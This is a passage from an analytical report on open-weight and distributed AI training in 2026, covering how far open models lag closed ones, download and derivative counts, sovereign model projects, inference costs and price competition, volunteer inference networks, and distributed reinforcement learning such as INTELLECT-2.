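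Epoch AI also concludes that distributed runs are unlikely to match the frontier this decade, but it is optimistic about the engineering. Sending only a quarter of the changes, as 4-bit numbers, would have let INTELLECT-1's organizers train a model about eight times larger over the same connections. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so training it would take about 64 times the compute. Covenant has since confirmed part of this by training a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 on about the same number of tokens. That took eight times the compute rather than 64, but bandwidth wasn't the limit.

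### What large companies gain from the same methods

Frontier labs have little reason to train over the public internet, because they can afford data centers that do the job more efficiently. But when they train across multiple sites, they face a milder form of the same problem with slow links, and the same remedies work.

Suppose a company connects two sites at a terabit per second, thousands of times faster than a good home connection. Sending an uncompressed update for a trillion-parameter model would take 32 seconds, which is too long to wait at every step. With SparseLoCo's compression, it would take about a fifth of a second, and the sites might need to send an update only once every 30 steps. The company could then rent a cheaper link or build its sites further apart. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on these methods, partly because the methods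 also make it easier to reuse older chips and survive hardware failures.

A large company also loses less by using these methods. DiLoCo's penalty grows with the number of participants, and a company has a handful of enormous sites, while a volunteer network might have thousands of small machines. Because the company owns all its sites, it needs neither Gauntlet to catch cheats nor spare copies of every slice in case strangers leave. If a better version of DiLoCo appears next year, both Google and Covenant's successors will be able to train larger models with it.

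## How much capability each route has put into other hands

Anyone with enough hardware can now run a model about as good as the best closed models of a few months earlier, because a handful of companies, mostly Chinese, have published their models' weights. Distributed training has given people much less capability. Covenant-72B, the best model trained this way, scores lower on some tests than a model Meta released in 2023, and there is little sign that anyone uses it.

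### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The leading developer of open models has changed repeatedly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted their derivatives, the new models people make by further training an existing one. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were based on models from the French company Mistral. Meta took the lead in 2024 with Llama 3 and 3.1, and its share peaked at 44% that August.

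In December 2024, V3 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became the top open model on Arena, which ranks models by people's blind votes between pairs of answers. Another Chinese developer, Alibaba, released Qwen3 in April 2025, the same month Meta released Llama 4. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads that September.

The strongest open-weight releases of 2026 came mainly from Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, when the model ranked third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In November it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which had scored above GPT-6 Astra on a broad index, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

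Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone can use, produced working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It built them from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the calculation:

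lag = D − T

D is the date an open model came out, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score about five months earlier, on November 18, 2025, with 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of it in August 2025, with 150.0.

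A small change in one model's score can change a lag like this a lot. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have been the first to match it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi's true score, so an average over several models is more reliable. Epoch AI's average lag for January to May 2026 was four months, or eight points on the index. In October 2025, it had found an average of three months and seven points.

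The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level open models have reached now, so it also doesn't predict how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Closed models took eight and a half months to gain the 9.4 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that pace, an open model would need about seven months to gain the 7.8 points between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

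Open models are further behind on some skills than on others. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

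K3 and K3.1 Pro came out after the period covered by the four-month average, and judging by their scores, the general gap may have narrowed since. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice. He adds that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. So K3 was a strong release but probably not a sudden leap. Four months is still the best estimate of the general gap, though the lag is longer for some of the skills that customers and governments care about most.

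### What the download counts measure

In August 2026, Hugging Face reported about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's open Qwen models from its site since the start of the year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's own figure is more than 3 billion because it includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope. The period it covers is unclear. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, calls it a cumulative total, whereas Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributes it to the previous six months.

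Totals for all Chinese models vary even more. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, but included only language models on Hugging Face. Chinese state media put the total at more than 10 billion in July and repeated that figure in November.

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches a small model every hour adds 8,760 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches Kimi K3 once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds one. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, so their customers' use doesn't appear in the count.

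Most downloads are of models far too small to compete with a frontier lab's best. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known, and models above 100 billion for about 1%. One old model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, mainly for search, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Qwen's models had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot's, although Moonshot's flagship model is stronger.

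Small models still affect who holds power, because people can use them for routine jobs without relying on a frontier lab. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. But counting downloads of Qwen, even a billion of them, overstates how many people have a replacement for Claude.

Lambert and Brand correct for size with a measure they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

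RAM = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among popular models in the same size range, b. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than that benchmark. GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, so American companies can still find many users when they release open models.

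### Derivatives and everyday use

Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people are building on a model, because they take more effort to make. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026. That was 4.7 times as many as for Llama, while Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen.

Some derivatives are only compressed or repackaged copies. Lambert and Brand left out common kinds of repackaging and still found that Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Their count depends on developers naming the model they started from, and it misses work that companies keep private. For example, BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories on Chinese open models. According to People's Daily, it detects microscopic defects on the production line and works out repairs.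 BOE can use it this way without publishing anything.

Token counts measure how much people use models, rather than how often they download or modify them. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Lambert and Brand had figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, so they may undercount model developers whose users are spread over many models.

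OpenRouter's customers are also a small and unusual group. They used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models in one week of November 2026, according to People's Daily, while people in China used more than 500 trillion tokens a day from all models. The OpenRouter total was about 3% of a week's use in China alone. OpenRouter's figures exclude anyone running downloaded weights on their own servers.

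None of these counts is good enough to rank two closely matched models, but all of them show that open weights have spread widely and that Qwen and DeepSeek lead in different areas. Qwen dominates small models and derivatives, while DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked for models above 250 billion parameters.

### Governments that want their own models

Governments have a particular reason to want a model that no foreign company can withdraw. The think tank CNAS keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, which are publicly funded efforts to build national AI capability outside the United States and China. Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) analyzes the 50 language-model projects in the index as of January 2026. Forty disclosed how they were building their models:

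| Approach | Projects |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 17 |
| Building on an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| Both | 4 |

Of the 40, 23 relied at least partly on weights that someone else had published. Some used several base models. Llama appeared 14 times, Mistral's models seven, Google's Gemma six and Qwen five. Chavez, who co-wrote the index, also found that 43 of the 50 projects had released their weights in some form or planned to.

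According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, there were about 63 model projects by June 2026, and 21 were training from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Llama was still the most common base, but the number of projects built on it remained at 14.

Training from scratch gives a government more control but usually produces a weaker model. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) notes that about two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters and all are far behind the frontier. They can still be good enough for a specific job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

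These projects also put the largest distributed run in perspective. South Korea's A.X K1, from a group led by the phone company SK Telecom, uses 33 billion parameters on each token and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that comes to

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about four times Covenant-72B's total. SK Telecom did it in 73 days with at most 1,536 chips.

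### The best distributed model beside its contemporaries

The data-center models that Lidin and colleagues compared with Covenant-72B were all older. Even so, Covenant's chat version scored lower than one of them, K2-Chat, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (40.9% against 45.4%). DeepSeek had reported 84.0% on the same test for its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, more than a year before Covenant's release. The two teams tested their models differently, but that can't account for much of the 43-point gap.

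The lag formula also applies to distributed models. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Covenant's chat version scored 55.0% and Llama 2's scored 63.2%. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Covenant in March 2026, so on this test the best distributed model was at least 32 months behind. But Covenant scored higher on a set of competition math problems, 26.3% to 10.7%.

Covenant also lacks features that people now expect. Its developers fine-tuned it only on examples without step-by-step reasoning, and on passages of up to 8,192 tokens, whereas Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a large body of code or documents. Kimi K2.5, released six weeks before Covenant, was trained with about 12 times as much compute.

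Hardly anyone appears to be building on Covenant. In mid-2026, Hugging Face's page for the paper by Lidin and colleagues listed five models that cited it, possibly including Covenant's own releases, and no datasets, demonstration apps or collections. The list leaves out anyone who uses the model without citing the paper, but the contrast with other models is still large. Qwen was gaining about 200 derivatives a day, and even the tenth most popular model of Covenant's size, an early Llama 3, had 3.4 million downloads.

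This is unsurprising for a model that was several years behind when it came out. People choose a model for what it can do, and someone who wants a free 70-billion-parameter model can get a better one from Alibaba or Meta. Covenant's value so far is in showing that the training method works.

### One dependence for another

Open weights have spread capability, but whether they have spread power depends on what happens when the supplier changes its mind. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese models to the cheap telephone networks that Chinese companies built across the developing world. Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit for a network in 2006, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the next contract between two Chinese suppliers.

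Sharma thinks countries using Chinese models will depend on the next release and on the products around the model, such as chips, cloud services and trained engineers. In 2025, for example, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Kimi K3's license also requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

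The concentration of downloads adds to the worry. About 200 models account for nearly half of all Hugging Face downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so a few developers' design choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on their work.

The main reply is that a downloaded model remains usable whatever its developer does next. Sharma accepts that weights differ from a Huawei switch in this respect. Sharma also considers the present dependence shallow, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is still free to leave.

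Meta's decline is a useful test of this reply, because Llama was once as dominant as Qwen is now. Meta released few open models after Llama 4 and kept its Muse Spark model closed in 2026. Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to none by August, when it had dropped out of the ten most-used models. People still downloaded Meta's models 227 million times in the first part of 2026, and Llama remained the most common base for governments' models.

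Old copies of models stayed useful to people who had built on them, while customers who wanted the best model switched suppliers within months. Neither group was locked in, which counts against the idea that wide use gives one company lasting power over its users. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and a ministry that had spent years building on Qwen would find it harder.

The users who left Llama had better models to switch to, but the alternatives would be weaker if all the Chinese labs stopped releasing weights. In Epoch AI's figures from May, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, almost 11 points below Kimi K2.6, a larger gap than the average between open and closed models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a comeback by Western open models in October, so this gap may have shrunk. Users of open models therefore depend less on any one company than on the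 small group of developers that can train a strong model and are willing to release its weights.

Some governments are hedging, and Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese bases, according to Sharma. The United Arab Emirates has gone further by pretraining its own models. In September 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2-Think, built on Qwen 2.5 with the Emirati company G42. A year later, the university had pretrained K2-Horizon itself, using about $3 million of chip time for the largest model's main run. At that price, a government that wants its own model can get a much better one by renting a cluster than by organizing another run like Covenant's.

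## Running downloaded models, and their effect on the price of AI services

Open weights can hold down a frontier lab's prices only if somebody can run the model at a competitive cost. For the largest open models, that takes a great deal of memory. Moonshot published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in a compressed format that uses about 4 bits for each one instead of the usual 16. At exactly 4 bits, the file would take up

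(2.8 × 10¹²) × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes, which is enough to fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The actual file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), because some of the numbers need more than 4 bits. That makes 20 chips, and every conversation needs extra working memory.

Newer chips have more memory, and AMD got K3 running on one server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Two of the eight-chip H200 servers that the K2-Horizon team used would also be enough, with about 700 gigabytes to spare. Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 chips for serving many people at once, according to the cloud company Northflank.

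A laptop can run a much smaller model. One with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each is a 4-gigabyte file. To write a token, the laptop has to read all of those weights from memory, so its top speed is roughly

tokens per second = memory speed / size of the weights used per token.

A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second can therefore generate about 25 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but those alone take up 52 gigabytes. Even if the laptop had room for the whole model, it would generate only about two tokens per second.

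Almost anyone can run a small model, and a university department can run a mid-sized one on a single server, but K3 needs equipment that few organizations own. Many of those that could afford it would leave it idle most of the time. At $2 per chip-hour, two H200 servers cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year, whether or not anyone is using them. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, so the same money would buy about 51 million output tokens a day, ignoring the smaller charge for input.

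A host can keep its servers busy by combining requests from many customers. Each chip can also handle more requests, because it can read a set of weights once and use it for many of them. Most people who use large open models therefore rent them from a host, even though they could download the weights for free.

### From chip rent to the price of a token

A host's basic cost is easy to work out:

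cost per million tokens = chips × rent per chip-hour / millions of tokens per hour

Processing one token with K3 takes about 2 × 104 billion, or 2.1 × 10¹¹, operations. Sixteen H200s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they can process about 30,000 tokens per second, or 110 million an hour. The cost is then

$32 / 110 ≈ $0.29 per million tokens.

This is a reasonable estimate for input, the text a customer sends, because the chips can process a long document all at once. Output costs more because the model writes one token at a time, and the chips are idle much of the time while weights load from memory. If the chips reach only 4% of their top speed, a million output tokens cost $2.90.

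Moonshot charges $3 for input and $15 for output, according to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), a Chinese news report on the price war. Although the estimates above leave out idle time, staff and profit, they suggest that another host could charge much less than Moonshot. But K3's license requires large hosts to get Moonshot's agreement, so competition should lower prices more for models with looser licenses.

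### Competition between hosts

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues tracked prices on OpenRouter in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). The number of hosts and other sellers there rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because new companies began serving open models. Fourteen open models each had at least ten hosts, while most closed models had a single seller. When several clouds sold the same closed model, they nearly always charged the same price. Open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score on a broad index.

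Hosts of the same model charge very different prices, though they would end up charging about the same if they were interchangeable. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same test questions to competing hosts of six open models and found that prices for a single model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster but no more accurate. On a set of math problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40% at one host and 75% at another. The question sets were small, so some of that spread may be chance, but hosts also compress models differently and run them with different software.

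A customer who picks the cheapest host may therefore get a damaged version of the model. In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task that He and colleagues tested, the cheapest host was clearly worse than the best one. Customers who check quality first can still save a lot, since the cheapest good host cost a median of 50% less than the most expensive one.

Because hosts are hard to compare, they have some power over prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% gains only slightly more than 10% in usage in the short run. If customers thought all hosts were equally good, far more would switch.

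Even a perfectly informed customer might not pay the lowest possible price, because an unusually efficient host only has to beat the next most efficient one and can still make a good profit. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes an auction in which hosts bid to answer requests. The lowest bidder that meets a quality standard wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. In experiments, the winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the standard.

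### What a closed lab can still charge

A closed lab has no rivals selling the same model, so it can charge extra for whatever its model does better. Suppose a company wants to automate its replies to customers. An open model costs 10 cents per reply and gets 10% of them wrong, and each mistake takes $5 of staff time to fix, so the full cost averages 60 cents per reply. A closed model that gets only 4% wrong requires an average of 20 cents of staff time per reply, so the lab can charge up to 40 cents per reply before the open model becomes the cheaper option.

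If a better open model then appears at the same price and gets 5% wrong, the full cost of using it is 35 cents, and the most the closed lab can charge falls to 15 cents. If the original open model had instead become free, the lab could still have charged 30 cents. In this example, a better open model limits the lab's price much more than a cheaper one does, and the company benefits even if it never switches to the open model.

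### Prices after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was an early test of how closed labs would react. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than the $15 OpenAI charged for its reasoning model o1. OpenAI didn't match this price right away. Its next large reasoning model, o3, came out that spring at $10, a third less than o1 but 18 times as much as R1.

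Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, because DeepSeek could not have sold R1 profitably at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This goes too far, because R1 shows only that a good reasoning model can be cheap to run, and o1 may have been much more expensive to run.

The timing is also ambiguous. Du's statistical test places the sharpest change in AI prices in May 2024, eight months before R1. DeepSeek had just released V2, an earlier cheap model, at $0.14, and OpenAI had also released GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Either release could have started the faster decline.

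Du finds that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest group of models and about every 1.55 years for the middle group, while prices for the most expensive models showed almost no trend. These figures come from only 62 price records, and even the trends for the two cheaper groups fit the data loosely. Still, we would expect this pattern if open models competed mainly at the bottom and middle of the market.

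### The price war of 2026

Closed labs reacted faster in 2026. On July 30, shortly after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%. It left the price of its best model, Sol, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The largest cut was to the model with the closest open competitors. According to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), a chart that OpenAI published with the announcement suggests that it made this cut because Luna, at its old price, would have been a worse deal than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

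OpenAI gave a different reason. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cuts as savings from more efficient software. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, OpenAI had reduced serving costs by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these are separate gains, they bring the cost of a token down to about

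0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70

of what it was, a saving of 30%. Luna's price fell by 80%. Unless OpenAI had other savings that it didn't mention, it must have given up a large part of its margin on Luna.

During the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be reacting mainly to each other in their pricing. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the already discounted price of its predecessor, and on the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 for 20% less than Opus 5. Woolf thinks the labs were responding to each other, but that a cut as large as 80% must also have had an outside cause. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, credits open-weight competitors with making the leading labs focus more on cost.

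By November the two labs' best models cost the same again, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Willison (2026). The main list prices, per million tokens, were:

| Model | Weights | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | September 2026 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
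| Kimi K3 | Open | August 2026 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | September 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | April 2026 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Open models are no longer always cheaper than closed ones. K3 costs more than GPT-6.1 Sol, while Luna is cheaper than DeepSeek V4 Flash for input and more expensive for output. Open weights can still work as a counterweight. If OpenAI made Luna cheap to avoid losing customers to DeepSeek, the customers who stay with OpenAI gain just as much.

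List prices also leave out a discount for text that the model processed earlier in the same conversation. Coding agents resend the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf thinks these repeated tokens account for most of what agents cost to run. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but it cut the rate for repeated text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Prices at the top of the market had therefore started to fall before list prices changed.

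### Competition, software and chips

Prices would have fallen to some extent even without open models, because chips and software keep improving. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

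They assumed that hosts of open models compete too hard to charge much more than their costs. Open models' prices should then fall only as software and chips improve, while closed models' prices can also fall because labs accept smaller margins:

fall in open prices = software × chips

fall in closed prices = software × chips × smaller margins

Dividing the fall in closed-model prices by the fall in open-model prices gives the effect of competition. To take made-up numbers, suppose closed prices fell sixfold in a year and open prices fell fourfold. Smaller margins would account for a factor of 6/4 = 1.5. If better chips account for a factor of 1.33 of the fall in open prices, software accounts for the remaining factor of 3. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software cut model prices by a factor of about three a year, a larger effect than either competition or chips.

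This is good evidence that open weights didn't cause most of the fall in prices. But the method measures how quickly margins shrank, not how large they would have been without open models. A lab with no competitors could have kept most of the savings from better software. So competition might have mattered a lot to customers even if margins hardly changed over the period studied. The data also end before the price war of 2026, when Luna's price fell much further than OpenAI's stated savings can explain.

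Other estimates are less direct. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. It says open models put pressure on established companies' prices but doesn't estimate how much. The economist Frank Nagle, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), estimates that without open models, buyers would have to spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more on running AI models.

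Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on model APIs had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Nagle's range is 4% to 15% of that. If Nagle assumes that closed labs would have kept their prices the same, the range is too low, because it leaves out any price increases they would have made once customers had no alternative.

### Customers who pay for the best

The leading labs have kept growing as prices have fallen. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, even though people could already download good models. Mills reports that Citadel Securities found total spending on AI was rising as the price per token fell. Woolf cites similar figures from Vercel, which routes requests to different models. By October 2026, Vercel's customers paid 43.3% of the April price per token but were spending more overall.

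Customers spend some of that money on more tokens and some on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of ability fell steeply in 2025, while the average price people paid per token stayed about the same. As old models got cheaper, customers moved to newer ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, partly because the models wrote far more tokens before answering.

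The price per token can also be misleading. DeepSeek's newest V4 Flash performs close to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding, but costs 28 cents for output that costs $25 from Anthropic, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a report for investors, compared models by how much it cost to complete a typical office task to a fixed standard. Opus 4.8 did it for about $2.56, while the model with the lowest price per token cost about $5.83. A cheap model that fails more often can take more attempts and more staff time. A single task doesn't show that Opus is usually the better deal, but the result explains how Anthropic can charge many times DeepSeek's price and keep its customers.

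Few businesses pay a host to run open models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* estimates that 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used a model-serving platform in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 42.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI. The businesses that used these platforms, though, spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the median. On OpenRouter, where switching between models is easy, US companies sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from early February 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

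A small group of heavy users can still affect everyone's prices, because a lab that doesn't want to lose them has to lower its public price unless it can offer them a private discount. But this pressure hasn't visibly narrowed the overall price gap between open and closed models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones, with no clear change since 2023. It didn't adjust for quality, and its results are too uncertain to rule out a substantial trend in either direction. Open and closed prices may have fallen together, leaving the gap unchanged.

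All of this fits the view that open weights mainly limit what labs can charge for work that an open model can already do. The price of the best models also fell by 20% between September and November 2026, but competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could explain that drop even if open models had no effect on it.

### Who keeps the savings

Competition among hosts pushes the price of running a model toward their costs, much of which is rent for chips. If chips are scarce, their owners could therefore raise the rent and take the savings for themselves. In the K3 example, raising the rent from $2 to $6 per chip-hour would increase the cost of a million input tokens from $0.29 to $0.88.

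The market is concentrated enough for this to be a real concern. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips and three companies had 74% of the cloud market.

So far, customers have still received much of the benefit. Chip owners charge by the hour, so a host pays less per token when better software lets it process three times as many tokens in an hour. Competition can then push hosts to pass the saving on to customers, even if Nvidia makes a large profit on every chip. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, this kind of improvement is the main reason prices have fallen.

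That could change if demand grows too fast. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley expects cheap Chinese models to increase total demand for computing. If chip production can't keep up, rents will rise and chip owners will keep more of the gain. More suppliers would help, and encouragingly, AMD had K3 running on its own chips as soon as the weights came out.

### Running a model on volunteers' machines

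People who want to avoid both the AI labs and the cloud providers could pool their own computers. In projects such as Petals, each volunteer's machine holds one slice of a model, as in Protocol Learning. This is slow because the model has to finish each token before starting the next, and each token usually takes a full trip through all the machines, according to Toth and Oprisa.

The amount of data isn't the problem. A model as wide as Pluralis-8B sends 5,120 numbers per token from one machine to the next, which takes less than a millisecond on a 200-megabit connection. But a message might take 50 milliseconds to cross the internet, however small it is. Ignoring the time for calculations, the speed for one user is

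tokens per second = 1 / (number of machines × delay per step).

With ten machines, that gives two tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes more than eight minutes. Kimi K3 would need at least 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each card were in a different home, each token would take 3.25 seconds and the same answer would take 54 minutes.

Long chains are also fragile. If each of the 65 machines is available 99% of the time, all of them are available together only

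0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 52%

of the time, so the network needs spare copies of every part. As with Protocol Learning, confidential requests would also have to pass through strangers' machines.

Grouping volunteers who live near one another could cut the delay to 5 milliseconds, which would bring K3 up to about three tokens per second. In speculative decoding, a small model on the user's own computer predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip. If it accepts an average of four tokens per trip, the answer arrives about four times sooner. The machines can also work on many people's requests at once. Each user still waits as long, but the network completes much more work, so it could be useful for jobs that can run overnight.

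Toth and Oprisa's BlockTrain avoids the one-token limit by producing a whole passage in a single trip through the machines. They tested it on three computers connected over the public internet with models of up to 75.8 billion parameters, and it was faster than an ordinary model split up in the same way. But they used the large models only to test speed, and the evidence that BlockTrain can write reasonable text comes from much smaller ones. It also needs a model trained for this method, so it can't speed up K3 or other ordinary models people have already downloaded.

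Volunteers can do much better with models that fit on one machine. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, so its owner can let other people use the model without splitting it across machines. A network of such machines could offer a decent small model at a useful speed and keep working when individual volunteers left. For a model the size of K3, people who don't want to depend on a commercial host would do better to share the cost of a server.

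## Distributed fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on downloaded models

People who can't afford to pretrain a good model can download one and train it further, and they can split that work among themselves over the internet. A company such as Alibaba makes the base model in its own data centers, and many independent parties then adapt it. Reinforcement learning, one way to adapt a model, works well over slow connections.

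### Why reinforcement learning suits slow connections

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained partly on strangers' computers. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which a machine can do without exchanging data with other contributors' machines.

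The attempts are only text, and INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 of them per round. Even at 10,000 tokens per attempt and four bytes per token, a round would total about 160 megabytes. A single gradient for a model of this size takes up 128 gigabytes, nearly 800 times as much.

Generating attempts and training on them also suit different hardware. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate attempts, while training needs a lot of arithmetic. Contributors can therefore generate attempts on cheaper chips while a small cluster does the training.

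The cluster still has to send new weights back to the contributors, which takes time. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the contributors keep generating attempts with an older version of the model while the cluster trains a newer one. A correct solution from a slightly older version is still correct, so the cluster can usually train on it.

Training on old attempts works only up to a point. In Prime Intellect's tests on a small model, attempts up to four steps old did no harm. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained well on attempts up to six steps old, but that training broke down at eleven.

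### One round of INTELLECT-2

Each round went as follows:

1. Prime Intellect's cluster published new weights, and relay servers passed the 62-gigabyte file on to contributors. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second.
2. Each contributor's machine picked its math and programming problems with a formula based on its address and the round number, so its owner couldn't choose easy ones. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem.
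3. The machine gave each attempt a 1 if the answer was right or the program passed every test, and a 0 otherwise. It subtracted a small penalty if the attempt missed a target length.
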